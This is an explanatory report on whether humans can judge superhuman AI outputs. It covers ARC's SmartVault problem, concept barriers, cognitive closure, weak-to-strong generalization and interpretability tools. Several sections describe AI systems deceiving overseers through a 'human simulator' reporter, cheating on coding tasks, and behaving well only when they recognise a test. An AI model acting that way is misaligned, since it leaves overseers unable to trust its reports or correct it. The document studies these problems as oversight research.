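The argument depends on a limited budget. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without any safeguards, because they fear that somebody will build the unsafe version if the safe one needs much more. Suppose the vault's AI costs $100 million to train, and the owner can afford to add 10% for safety. If it would cost $1 billion to train assistants that could discover and explain the transistor effect, she will have to do without the explanation, even though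 she is capable of understanding it. ARC says in the prize announcement that it expects people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or AI assistance, but not within the available budget.

ARC's position is therefore compatible with the argument from the Church-Turing thesis. In this report's terms, the transistor effect is a concept people could learn, but teaching it would take too much time.

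The vault's owner needs a different kind of help from the reviewer of the million-line program, even though someone who holds the time view could reply that she is also short of time, since enough of it would solve the problem. The reviewer needs only a pointer to the faulty line. If a debater pointed the owner to the right transistor, she still wouldn't see the problem, and the AI that found the attack might have no way of explaining it to her.

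The strength of this argument depends on how much gradient descent can learn that science can't, which Christiano and colleagues didn't measure. They said only that such a gap looked plausible, and that a builder might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The protein example makes it believable that a model can predict more than people can explain, but it doesn't show that anyone would ever need the unexplained part to catch a theft.

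### When the familiar concepts disappear

If gradient descent is a better way to learn about the world than science, perhaps people could use it to improve their own beliefs. This is the idea behind *imitative generalization*. A computer searches through possible changes to what people believe and estimates how well people with AI assistants would predict the camera footage if they adopted each one. It keeps the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. If this worked, people would get the best beliefs achievable with the available resources, even if science could not have found them with the same resources.

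Christiano and colleagues consider this proposal even more speculative, but again grant that it works. The problem then is *ontology mismatch*. They hope that the new beliefs would add an account of transistors and leave ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the most accurate beliefs don't include those ideas at all. If the tenth-century householder had a complete set of equations for every particle in his house and could solve them, he could predict the reading of any instrument, but he might not be able to work out which symbols related to his being too hot.

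People might still be able to find the connection. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation that runs our universe, along with a computer to run it on. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, but people could watch the simulation run and perhaps work out within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday things. The right match might even seem obvious once someone had found it. But Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this hope and wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, because a wrong match could produce a human simulator again.

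They did not think unfamiliar physics was likely to cause trouble. If an AI discovered deeper physical laws, science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up, and the new laws would probably be fairly easy to connect with the old ones, so the attack on the transistors is a simple illustration rather than a forecast. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's way of representing the world is neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, but different in a way we have no good language to describe. Their example was large language models, in which researchers recognise some structures and computations but fail to recognise many others.

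They also looked for ways to make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator when both reporters give the same answers. For example, developers could penalise a reporter for the computation it uses. The human simulator has to work out a person's beliefs from the footage, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the predictor's model of the world is vastly larger than a person's, the translation could take longer than the simulation. The other penalties they tried also had counterexamples. Christiano still put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

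The problem may also not matter much. Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes that they think optimists implicitly hold. One is that an AI trained to answer easy questions correctly will go on to answer hard ones honestly. The other is that developers will need debate and similar methods only for fairly weak AIs, which can then help find better methods for stronger ones. The counterexamples don't rule out either possibility, but they do show that debate and amplification can't guarantee good oversight, even if researchers solve every problem caused by long arguments.

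### Whether human and AI concepts converge

Ontology mismatch would be a smaller problem if any system that learned about the world ended up with roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he hypothesizes that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of its effects on the room around it. He also hypothesizes that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people ordinarily use.

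Wentworth argues in his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does. If the behaviour of a gas depended on the position of every molecule, nobody could have discovered a law about its pressure.

The hypothesis would not remove the concept barrier, because people can lack even a concept as natural as pressure, as the householder did. But if the hypothesis is right, an AI's concept of pressure will be much like an engineer's, so it should be possible to teach. The AI's model of the world should also contain something that corresponds to "diamond", so the direct translator would have only a short translation to make.

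Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He thinks Yudkowsky believes that an AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. If so, a faithful translation of a human idea into the AI's internal language might be extremely long. Developers would struggle to give the AI instructions that it understood as they did, and trying to read its thoughts would give them only rough correlations. Wentworth agrees that this would justify Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism, but he gives only about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the AI's concepts.

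Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less than this suggests. In his reply, Yudkowsky expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that only help to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what can be done with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no equivalent of "easy to understand", because it has nothing like human effort. It might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different methods. He also suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers can reliably direct an AI toward any goal. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

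If Yudkowsky is right about where the overlap lies, the diamond is a comparatively easy case, since its location is a physical fact. A judge would have more trouble deciding, for example, whether a plan leaves people in control, because the answer depends on human ideas about choice and understanding.

Some experiments support convergence. Shallow Review's overview *Natural abstractions* lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, which compares models trained on images with models trained on text. Using a set of captioned pictures, Huh and colleagues checked whether an image model and a language model treated the same items as most similar to one another. The more capable language models agreed more closely with the image models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.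 Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference still to explain.

Another, less encouraging explanation for the result is that models may converge on human concepts because those concepts shaped their training data. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly recorded things of a size and kind that people notice. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the result about an AI that learned mainly from its own experiments or from data that no person had looked at.

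The evidence against convergence is no stronger. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) points out that language models learn from a distorted version of text. For example, they receive "tree" and "Tree" as unrelated symbols, while the different meanings of the word share the same symbols. Most individual neurons in these models look like gibberish, and some that seem to make sense at first stop making sense on closer inspection. But much of this may be because networks store many features in overlapping groups of neurons, in which case researchers may eventually learn to separate the features.

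The same post raises a more serious objection, which applies even if AIs do learn human concepts. A model predicts people's behaviour better if it learns the test they actually use to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake passes that test. What people would call a tree after studying all the relevant biology is much less useful for predicting what they say now, so training on human text does little to teach the model that concept. Finding the human concept of a tree inside an AI might therefore only give developers another human simulator. The post offers some hope that the AI will need a concept of real trees for its own purposes, but says that its concepts will probably move further from human ones as its abilities grow.

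In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to translate into the other's. This bears directly on ontology mismatch, but it assumes that the two agents already predict equally well. That assumption fails in the SmartVault example, where only the AI can predict the effects of the transistor attack. The theorem may therefore help people who have already adopted a new set of beliefs connect it with their old ones, but it doesn't make the new beliefs easier to acquire.

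### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

When ARC announced its prizes, it suspected that better training data would not solve the problem and that any solution would require examining a model's internal structure. Its research has since moved in that direction. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more specific goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than anyone could by testing it on random inputs.

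Random tests often miss rare catastrophic behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. ARC wants to use the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, without needing to see an example. Developers could then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the difference between the two kinds of estimate with a problem about prime factors. Every whole number gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. The usual estimate would be 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble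 the checked ones. A *mechanistic* estimate instead relies on reasons to expect an average of zero. Each unchecked number therefore has an expected score of zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

For an AI, this means never treating good behaviour in tests as evidence about untested cases. This rule is attractive if the AI might behave well only because it recognises a test. The researcher does not claim that the approach always works, and admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

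ARC has made it work for some simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random, untrained weights. If the layers are wide enough, ARC's method estimates the network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. But an untrained network hasn't learned anything that people might fail to understand. The post says the method must handle trained networks to be of any practical use, and ARC is still working on this.

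Other parts of the plan are less developed. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag cases in which a result looks good for an unusual reason, such as when the camera shows a diamond because of a screen rather than because the diamond is there. This is the closest of ARC's current ideas to the original SmartVault problem. According to the ARC researcher, nobody has managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly a low priority. ARC has also spent little time recently on what behaviour it would train a model towards.

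Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the programme as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, to which he gives less than an even chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. This second bet comes close to denying the 2021 counterexample, in which gradient descent learns things that are far harder to explain than to learn. Christiano hopes that gradient descent could find the explanations too.

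He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before then. He writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AIs typically expect it to fail at some point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. That would be a concept barrier, and he says nobody knows when it will arrive.

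ARC's explanations might not help a judge understand anything. *Competing with sampling*, 4o4 AI's summary of ARC's 2025 post, reports that they may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the model itself. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimate. ARC began by asking how an AI could tell people what it knows, and it now hopes to make AI safe without anyone having to learn the AI's concepts.

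## The view that some ideas are closed to human minds

ARC expects that people could learn the facts they are missing, given enough time or AI help. Several philosophers have argued that people could never understand some ideas, however long they studied and however good their teachers were. Their arguments were about consciousness and physics, not about checking an AI's work, but if they are right, some concept barriers may be permanent.

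### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea its usual name, *cognitive closure*. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that type of mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it.

McGinn bases his general argument on a comparison with other animals. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat cannot, but the property of being an electron is presumably closed to the monkey, even though electrons are still real. Human minds are also biological products with their own strengths and blind spots, so he thinks it would be dogmatic to assume that people can know everything.

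McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that something needed explaining, and it would then stay puzzled forever. People can form concepts that this mind can't, but they too must form them in some particular way, and he sees no guarantee that this way is good enough for every problem they can state.

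McGinn admits that the argument so far shows only that closure is possible. He then argues that human minds are in fact closed to whatever property of the brain makes it conscious, though he is sure that this property exists and is perfectly natural. When we look inward, we find only our experiences, not how they depend on the brain. A theory of that dependence would also have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. To understand the theory, we would need a concept of that experience. McGinn thinks we cannot form one because we never have the experience, just as someone born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red. Unless we can form that concept after all, the theory is closed to us too.

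The bat example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom McGinn credits with arguing that there may be properties we can never grasp. According to *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), Nagel argues that some facts about what one creature experiences cannot be represented objectively or from any other creature's point of view. This limit would differ from a lack of brainpower, because a much cleverer human would still lack a bat's point of view. Nagel was less pessimistic than McGinn, however, and speculated that people might devise an objective way of describing experiences.

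The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they can't. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that whatever lets us do science also limits the science we can do. A rat, he says, will fail a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training it gets, because it lacks the concept. He adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the organism. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can't, although he concedes that people can sometimes match them with instruments.

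### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, rejects closure altogether. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer does. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can supply more of both. His argument is close to the Church-Turing argument for debate, but it is about having thoughts rather than checking them.

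Someone might object that another kind of mind could have special hardware for concepts that ours can't hold. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that any such hardware only exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and a person fitted with one could do whatever the special hardware allowed.

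The astrophysicist Martin Rees takes the opposite view. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes his suggestion that we may be no more aware of some crucial concepts than a monkey is of Darwinism. Deutsch replies to Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that opens the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can provide it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers a realm that only superhumans can explain no better than a realm of gods.

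The second half of this reply is weak. McGinn thinks consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that people can't reach. Deutsch can treat "inexplicable to us" as "inexplicable" only if people can explain everything that has an explanation, which is the point in dispute. His argument about method is stronger, since anyone stuck on a question can declare the answer closed to human minds, and it is hard to see what would prove them wrong. That is a good reason to keep working on a question, but it doesn't show that people could understand every answer.

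Deutsch's own theory is hard to test for a similar reason. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could learn to. He blamed their "software", meaning their interests, culture and existing ideas, and compared them to his relatives, who quickly learned foreign languages once they were forced to migrate. But if lack of interest or preparation can explain any failure to learn, no failure could count against the theory.

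Deutsch's remarks about apes also suggest that universal hardware isn't enough. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's brain, at the level of neurons, could give it a fully human intellect. Yet nobody could get the same result by teaching the ape. A brain might therefore be physically able to hold a concept that its owner could never learn, and that concept would count as closed. Deutsch can rule out closed concepts for people only if they already have software that can build any explanation. In his book, he suggests that humans acquired this ability in a single jump, but admits that we have little explanation of it.

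### Tools, notation and colleagues

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a more modest case against McGinn and Chomsky. They claim only that nobody can infer from the limits of the human brain that some ideas are closed to human minds, not that people can understand everything.

Vlerick first distinguishes a way of representing something from the thing represented. One creature might describe a location with two coordinates, while another picks a square on a grid, then a smaller square inside it, and so on. Neither may be able to think as the other does, but both can find the same point equally precisely. Similarly, alien scientists might have theories that no human could follow, while people described the same facts in human terms. So even if some theories are unthinkable for us, it doesn't follow that some facts are out of reach. The argument doesn't guarantee that every fact has a human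 description, and it is little help to a person judging an AI's answer that is written in terms no human could follow.

Vlerick also argues that McGinn and Chomsky consider only the unaided mind. McGinn compared our hopeless attempts to answer certain questions to attempts to fly, but Vlerick points out that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Writing, mathematics, instruments and colleagues let people think new things as well as think faster. Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein, drawing on mathematics and other people's work, conceived of them differently. Even a colour-blind man can learn from his wife which objects are red and treat them accordingly, without ever seeing the colour.

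In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish two failures that McGinn treats as one. People are *representationally closed* to something if they can never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically closed* to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Perhaps nobody can picture a particle being in two places at once, but physicists have equations that describe such particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's bafflement about consciousness is no evidence about whether people can produce a true theory of it.

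*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives a mathematical example, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Few people would claim they can visualise one, but anyone can count its edges. Each corner corresponds to a different string of four digits, all 0s or 1s, so there are 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose strings differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at every corner. Since each edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. A person who had worked through this could reject a claim that a tesseract has 40 edges.

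The distinction deals with McGinn's bafflement better than with his argument about bats, which concerns whether we can form a certain concept at all. Vlerick and Boudry could answer that we might have a theory that refers to the bat's experience and predicts when it occurs, without knowing what the experience is like. The colour-blind man has that sort of knowledge of red. Such knowledge would be enough for most purposes, but perhaps not for deciding whether some change had made the bat's life worse.

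Chomsky's history of physics suggests that he would accept much of this but draw a gloomier conclusion. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood a phenomenon only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that reproduced it. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Scientists eventually stopped asking how it could do this and settled for an intelligible theory of it. Chomsky thinks they lowered their aims, and that the world itself remained as inconceivable as before. Boudry and colleagues object that if we can be "closed" to something and still have excellent science about it, closure is a much less serious limit than it sounds.

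Boudry and colleagues seem right when it comes to judging work. An engineer can tell whether a satellite will stay in its planned orbit without being able to conceive how the Earth pulls on it. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure*, a philosophical reply, defends McGinn by arguing that real cognitive access to something requires an inner grasp of it. But even if the engineer lacks such access, she can still reject a bad orbit.

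Their appeal to colleagues is less convincing. They say that no single scientist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, although the scientific community as a whole does. But each detail was presumably understood by somebody. The example shows that a group can have more concepts than one person can, but not that it can have a concept none of its members could learn.

### Following rules without understanding them

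A householder could check a neural network's arithmetic and still be unable to judge the blueprint it produced. If thinking is computation, a person could likewise work through every step by which a superhuman physicist reached a conclusion, even if she could never understand the physicist's concepts.

The standard illustration of what she would still lack is the *Chinese room*, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to look up which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding.

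Many philosophers reply to Searle that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. A commenter discussing Deutsch's book takes a similar view of Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. But people who hold this view can still agree with Searle that the man himself doesn't understand, and his understanding is what matters when we ask whether a person can judge an AI's work. Deutsch could accept this too, since he treats running programs and explaining things as separate abilities.

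Suppose someone passes a lease into the room and asks, in Chinese, whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The man follows the rules and writes the characters for "yes". He has given a lawyer's answer without knowing that anyone had asked about a deposit, so if the lease were his own, he might still sign it the next day.

If the book also told him how to translate the question and the answer into English, he could act on the verdict, but he would be relying on the book as a client relies on a lawyer. By doing every step himself, he could make sure that nobody had tampered with the calculation, but he would learn nothing about whether the book was right. If the AI whose work he was judging had written the book, he would only be copying out the AI's opinion of its own work.

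People can sometimes check work by following rules they don't understand. A clerk can catch most typing errors in an account number by checking its final digit, without knowing why the method works. But she needs a good reason to trust the rules, and she has to understand the result, such as "this number is wrong". Mathematicians proved which errors the clerk's method can detect, and other people can check their proof. Nobody has a comparable proof about the judgement of a superhuman mind. Vlerick and Boudry describe a scientist who accepts a theory she can't grasp because it came from thorough research and testing. That may be reasonable, but she has assessed the research and testing rather than the theory itself.

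The physicist working with a tesseract or quantum equations knows what her symbols refer to, can set up a new problem, and can notice when an answer must be wrong. The man in the room can do none of these things, however fast he works. An intuitive picture might help the physicist, but she can judge results without one.

Arbital's account of strong cognitive uncontainability leaves open whether any useful domains are conceptually closed to people's internal understanding, and whether a superintelligent machine would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them. It treats simulating another mind with paper and rules as a trivial exception. The air-conditioner example can't settle either question, because a tenth-century householder could have learned the physics.

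### What could show that a concept is closed

Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to a solution. Vlerick adds that nobody can predict what tools people will have, just as Aristotle could not have foreseen the ones that led to relativity. By this standard, no record of failure could prove that a concept is closed to human minds.

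But that standard is too strict. Nobody has tried every possible tool on chimpanzees, yet few people doubt that quantum mechanics is closed to them. A good theory of how people form concepts might justify similar confidence about a human limit. McGinn later sketched one, in which people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine in lawful ways. If that were true, anything that couldn't be described this way would be closed to us. Vlerick doubts the premise, because economics, climate science and epidemiology don't seem to work like that. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further, saying that McGinn's thesis expresses an intuition rather than a proper argument.

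Experiments could also provide evidence of a human limit, if people had a teacher who already had the concept. We can test a rat for the concept of a prime number because we have it ourselves. A test of humans would need another kind of mind as the teacher, such as an AI that reliably solved a class of problems no one else could solve, with answers that people could check. Suppose people learned many other new ideas from this AI but made no progress with this concept, whatever their age, talent, training, notation or software. That would suggest a limit, because if the concept were merely hard, some people should do better than others, and better teaching should help at least a little.

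The test would have to use new cases, because a feeling of understanding proves little. Aristotle's physics seemed obvious to many people even though it was wrong. The test would also have to exclude anyone who was only following memorised rules, like the man in the Chinese room. If people still failed, the AI might be a poor teacher, or its answers might come from a mass of statistical associations with no single concept behind them. Repeated failure could therefore make it likely, but never certain, that the concept was closed to human minds, while one person who learned it and applied it to new cases would show that it wasn't.

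Boudry and colleagues think that if human knowledge does have a limit, people probably won't reach it suddenly. Research might instead become slower and more expensive, and yield less and less. It would then be hard to tell a concept closed to human minds from one that was too expensive to learn.

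## The view that people should judge the system instead of its output

A judge who can't learn the concepts behind an output might still be able to decide whether to trust the system that produced it. People often do this. A patient who knows no surgery can't assess a surgeon's technique, but he can ask where she trained and how her other patients did.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls these two kinds of judgement *output-focused* and *process-focused* evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, an output-focused reader would try to follow the physics, while a process-focused reader would look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at how other physicists had reviewed it.

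Many judgements rely on both the output and the system that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could have invented it. Carlsmith points out that if Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily, so the story would be much weaker evidence.

Carlsmith suspects that debate and splitting up the work won't help much with the hardest outputs. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, assessing a new piece of string theory. They seem unlikely to succeed, even if someone divides the work into small tasks and AIs debate the relevant points in front of them. Human string theorists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory. This is an intuition, not an experimental result, but it fits the case of the householder,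 whose clerks could not help him judge the blueprint.

When people can learn little from an AI's output, they have to rely more on what they know about the system. They can learn about the system from its behaviour on tasks they can judge, or from its internal workings.

### Relying on good behaviour to carry over

*Generalisation* is the extent to which a model's learning on some tasks carries over to others. Developers could train an AI only on work that people can judge, and rely on it to behave as well on the rest. Carlsmith suggests a way to test this. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which would give them some evidence about level 3.

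In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in 2023 by using a small AI model in place of the human judge. They first trained the small model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. They also trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

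A student that only copied its supervisor would score no better than the supervisor. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures how much better it does:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5.

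GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where the labels disagreed, it recovered nearly 80%. But on chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which matters for oversight because RLHF depends on such predictions.

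Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can outperform its supervisor because it already learned most of what it needs in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities people want it to use. If so, an AI could make good use of a concept that its judge lacks.

But the student might learn to predict its supervisor's judgments, including the mistaken ones, which is the human simulator problem from the SmartVault example. Students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

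Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look too easy. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, so imitating people may be easier for them than imitating a smaller model was for GPT-4. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks in the experiments, but nobody will have written down knowledge that only an AI has.

The weak supervisor also differs from a human judge who lacks a concept, because it had learned from correct answers before it labelled anything. Nobody could prepare a human judge this way for cases that depend on an idea no human has.

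Later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), have kept the same training steps and measure. In the image experiments in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Burns and colleagues had also found that PGR fell with larger students in chess, but it rose with them on language tasks, so a trend on one kind of task may not hold on another.

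*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's errors. They imply that the supervisor has to be accurate and well *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The student also must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long, or it will learn the supervisor's mistakes. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, when the models predict quantities instead of choosing categories, the student must beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

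A person who lacks a concept may be very badly calibrated. The SmartVault's owner would be almost certain that her diamond was safe, and wrong every time the AI's plan used the transistor attack. If the AI disagreed with her, she couldn't take the disagreement as evidence that it knew more than she did unless she knew that the assumptions behind the proof held.

AI agents now do some of this research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wen and colleagues in which agents try to improve scores on measures that humans designed, such as PGR. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design the measures too at some point, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the later research that relied on it.

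If an AI is trained on easier tasks, the judge has to understand whether its good behaviour on those tasks will carry over to the harder one. She still lacks the concept she would need to judge the harder task directly, but the change may help her a great deal, since she can study error rates and compare models without understanding string theory.

### Reading the system's internal state

Carlsmith's other source of evidence is *transparency*, which means finding out what is happening inside an AI. If people could tell what an AI was trying to do, they could have strong evidence that it was doing its best for them, even when they couldn't assess the result. Tools that only ruled out some kinds of active deception would also be useful.

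In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a method for reading some of a model's internal state as words. A language model keeps its intermediate results in long lists of numbers. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the researchers measured how a small change in those numbers affects the chance that the model will produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts so that the result would reflect a general tendency to produce the word rather than its use in one particular text.

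The resulting tool, the *Jacobian lens*, turns an internal state into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. So the lens had revealed something the model used to work out its answers.

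Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the model's internal state that a small number of these word patterns can describe. Only some of the model's processing depends on it. In one test, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when they asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

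In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain width. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping the number patterns could change that answer, but it didn't change where the model broke its lines. The model was therefore using information about length that the lens couldn't show until someone asked for it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people can think about where to go shopping while their brains adjust their posture without their noticing.

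The J-space typically accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the numbers a model uses to represent a concept. In a test where the model had to name something it had thought of, swapping the J-space part of that concept for another concept's put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else did so in only 5%. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the figures don't mean that 93% of a model's thoughts are hidden. But Gurnee and colleagues showed that a model can use information without representing it in a form that it can put into words.

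Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for bad intentions. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When someone asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens at the start of its response. A comparison model without that training showed almost no such words on 40 ordinary coding requests. But they already knew that the first model had learned to cheat, and they chose which words to count, so the result is weaker evidence that the lens would find a fault nobody suspected.

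If the word "fake" appeared in the lens while the SmartVault's AI was preparing a plan, it might similarly warn the owner, which is part of what an honest reporter would do. People can describe an AI's intentions in ordinary words, so reading its internal state could let a judge get around the concept barrier for questions about those intentions. However, the vault's AI only looks for footage that will please the owner, so it could choose the transistor attack without representing it as a trick.

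The lens also can't translate an idea that has no human name. It only shows concepts that match a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (an instruction hidden in material that an AI reads) appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to cover longer phrases, but they expect some abstract concepts to be spread thinly over many words. In some places, they couldn't make sense of the words the lens produced. These words might be noise or might reflect real content that the researchers failed to recognise. If they reflect an unfamiliar concept, the judge faces the concept barrier again when she tries to interpret them.

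Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that needed several reasoning steps, but hardly fell on simple classification. A model working out a new and complicated scheme would therefore probably leave some trace there. But harmful behaviour that had become routine might leave none, just as the model could break its lines correctly without any numbers appearing in the lens.

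### When nobody can check the result

Whether they rely on generalisation or transparency, people still have to judge the system, and they may be unable to. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to it. Calculating PGR, for example, requires scores based on correct answers. Burns and colleagues had those answers, but acknowledged that there will be none for tasks that people can't evaluate.

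Suppose researchers want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. They can't reliably judge the designs, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The two tasks look similar, and an AI that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the AI will learn to predict the results of poor tests, and researchers won't be able to tell from its high score that anything is wrong.

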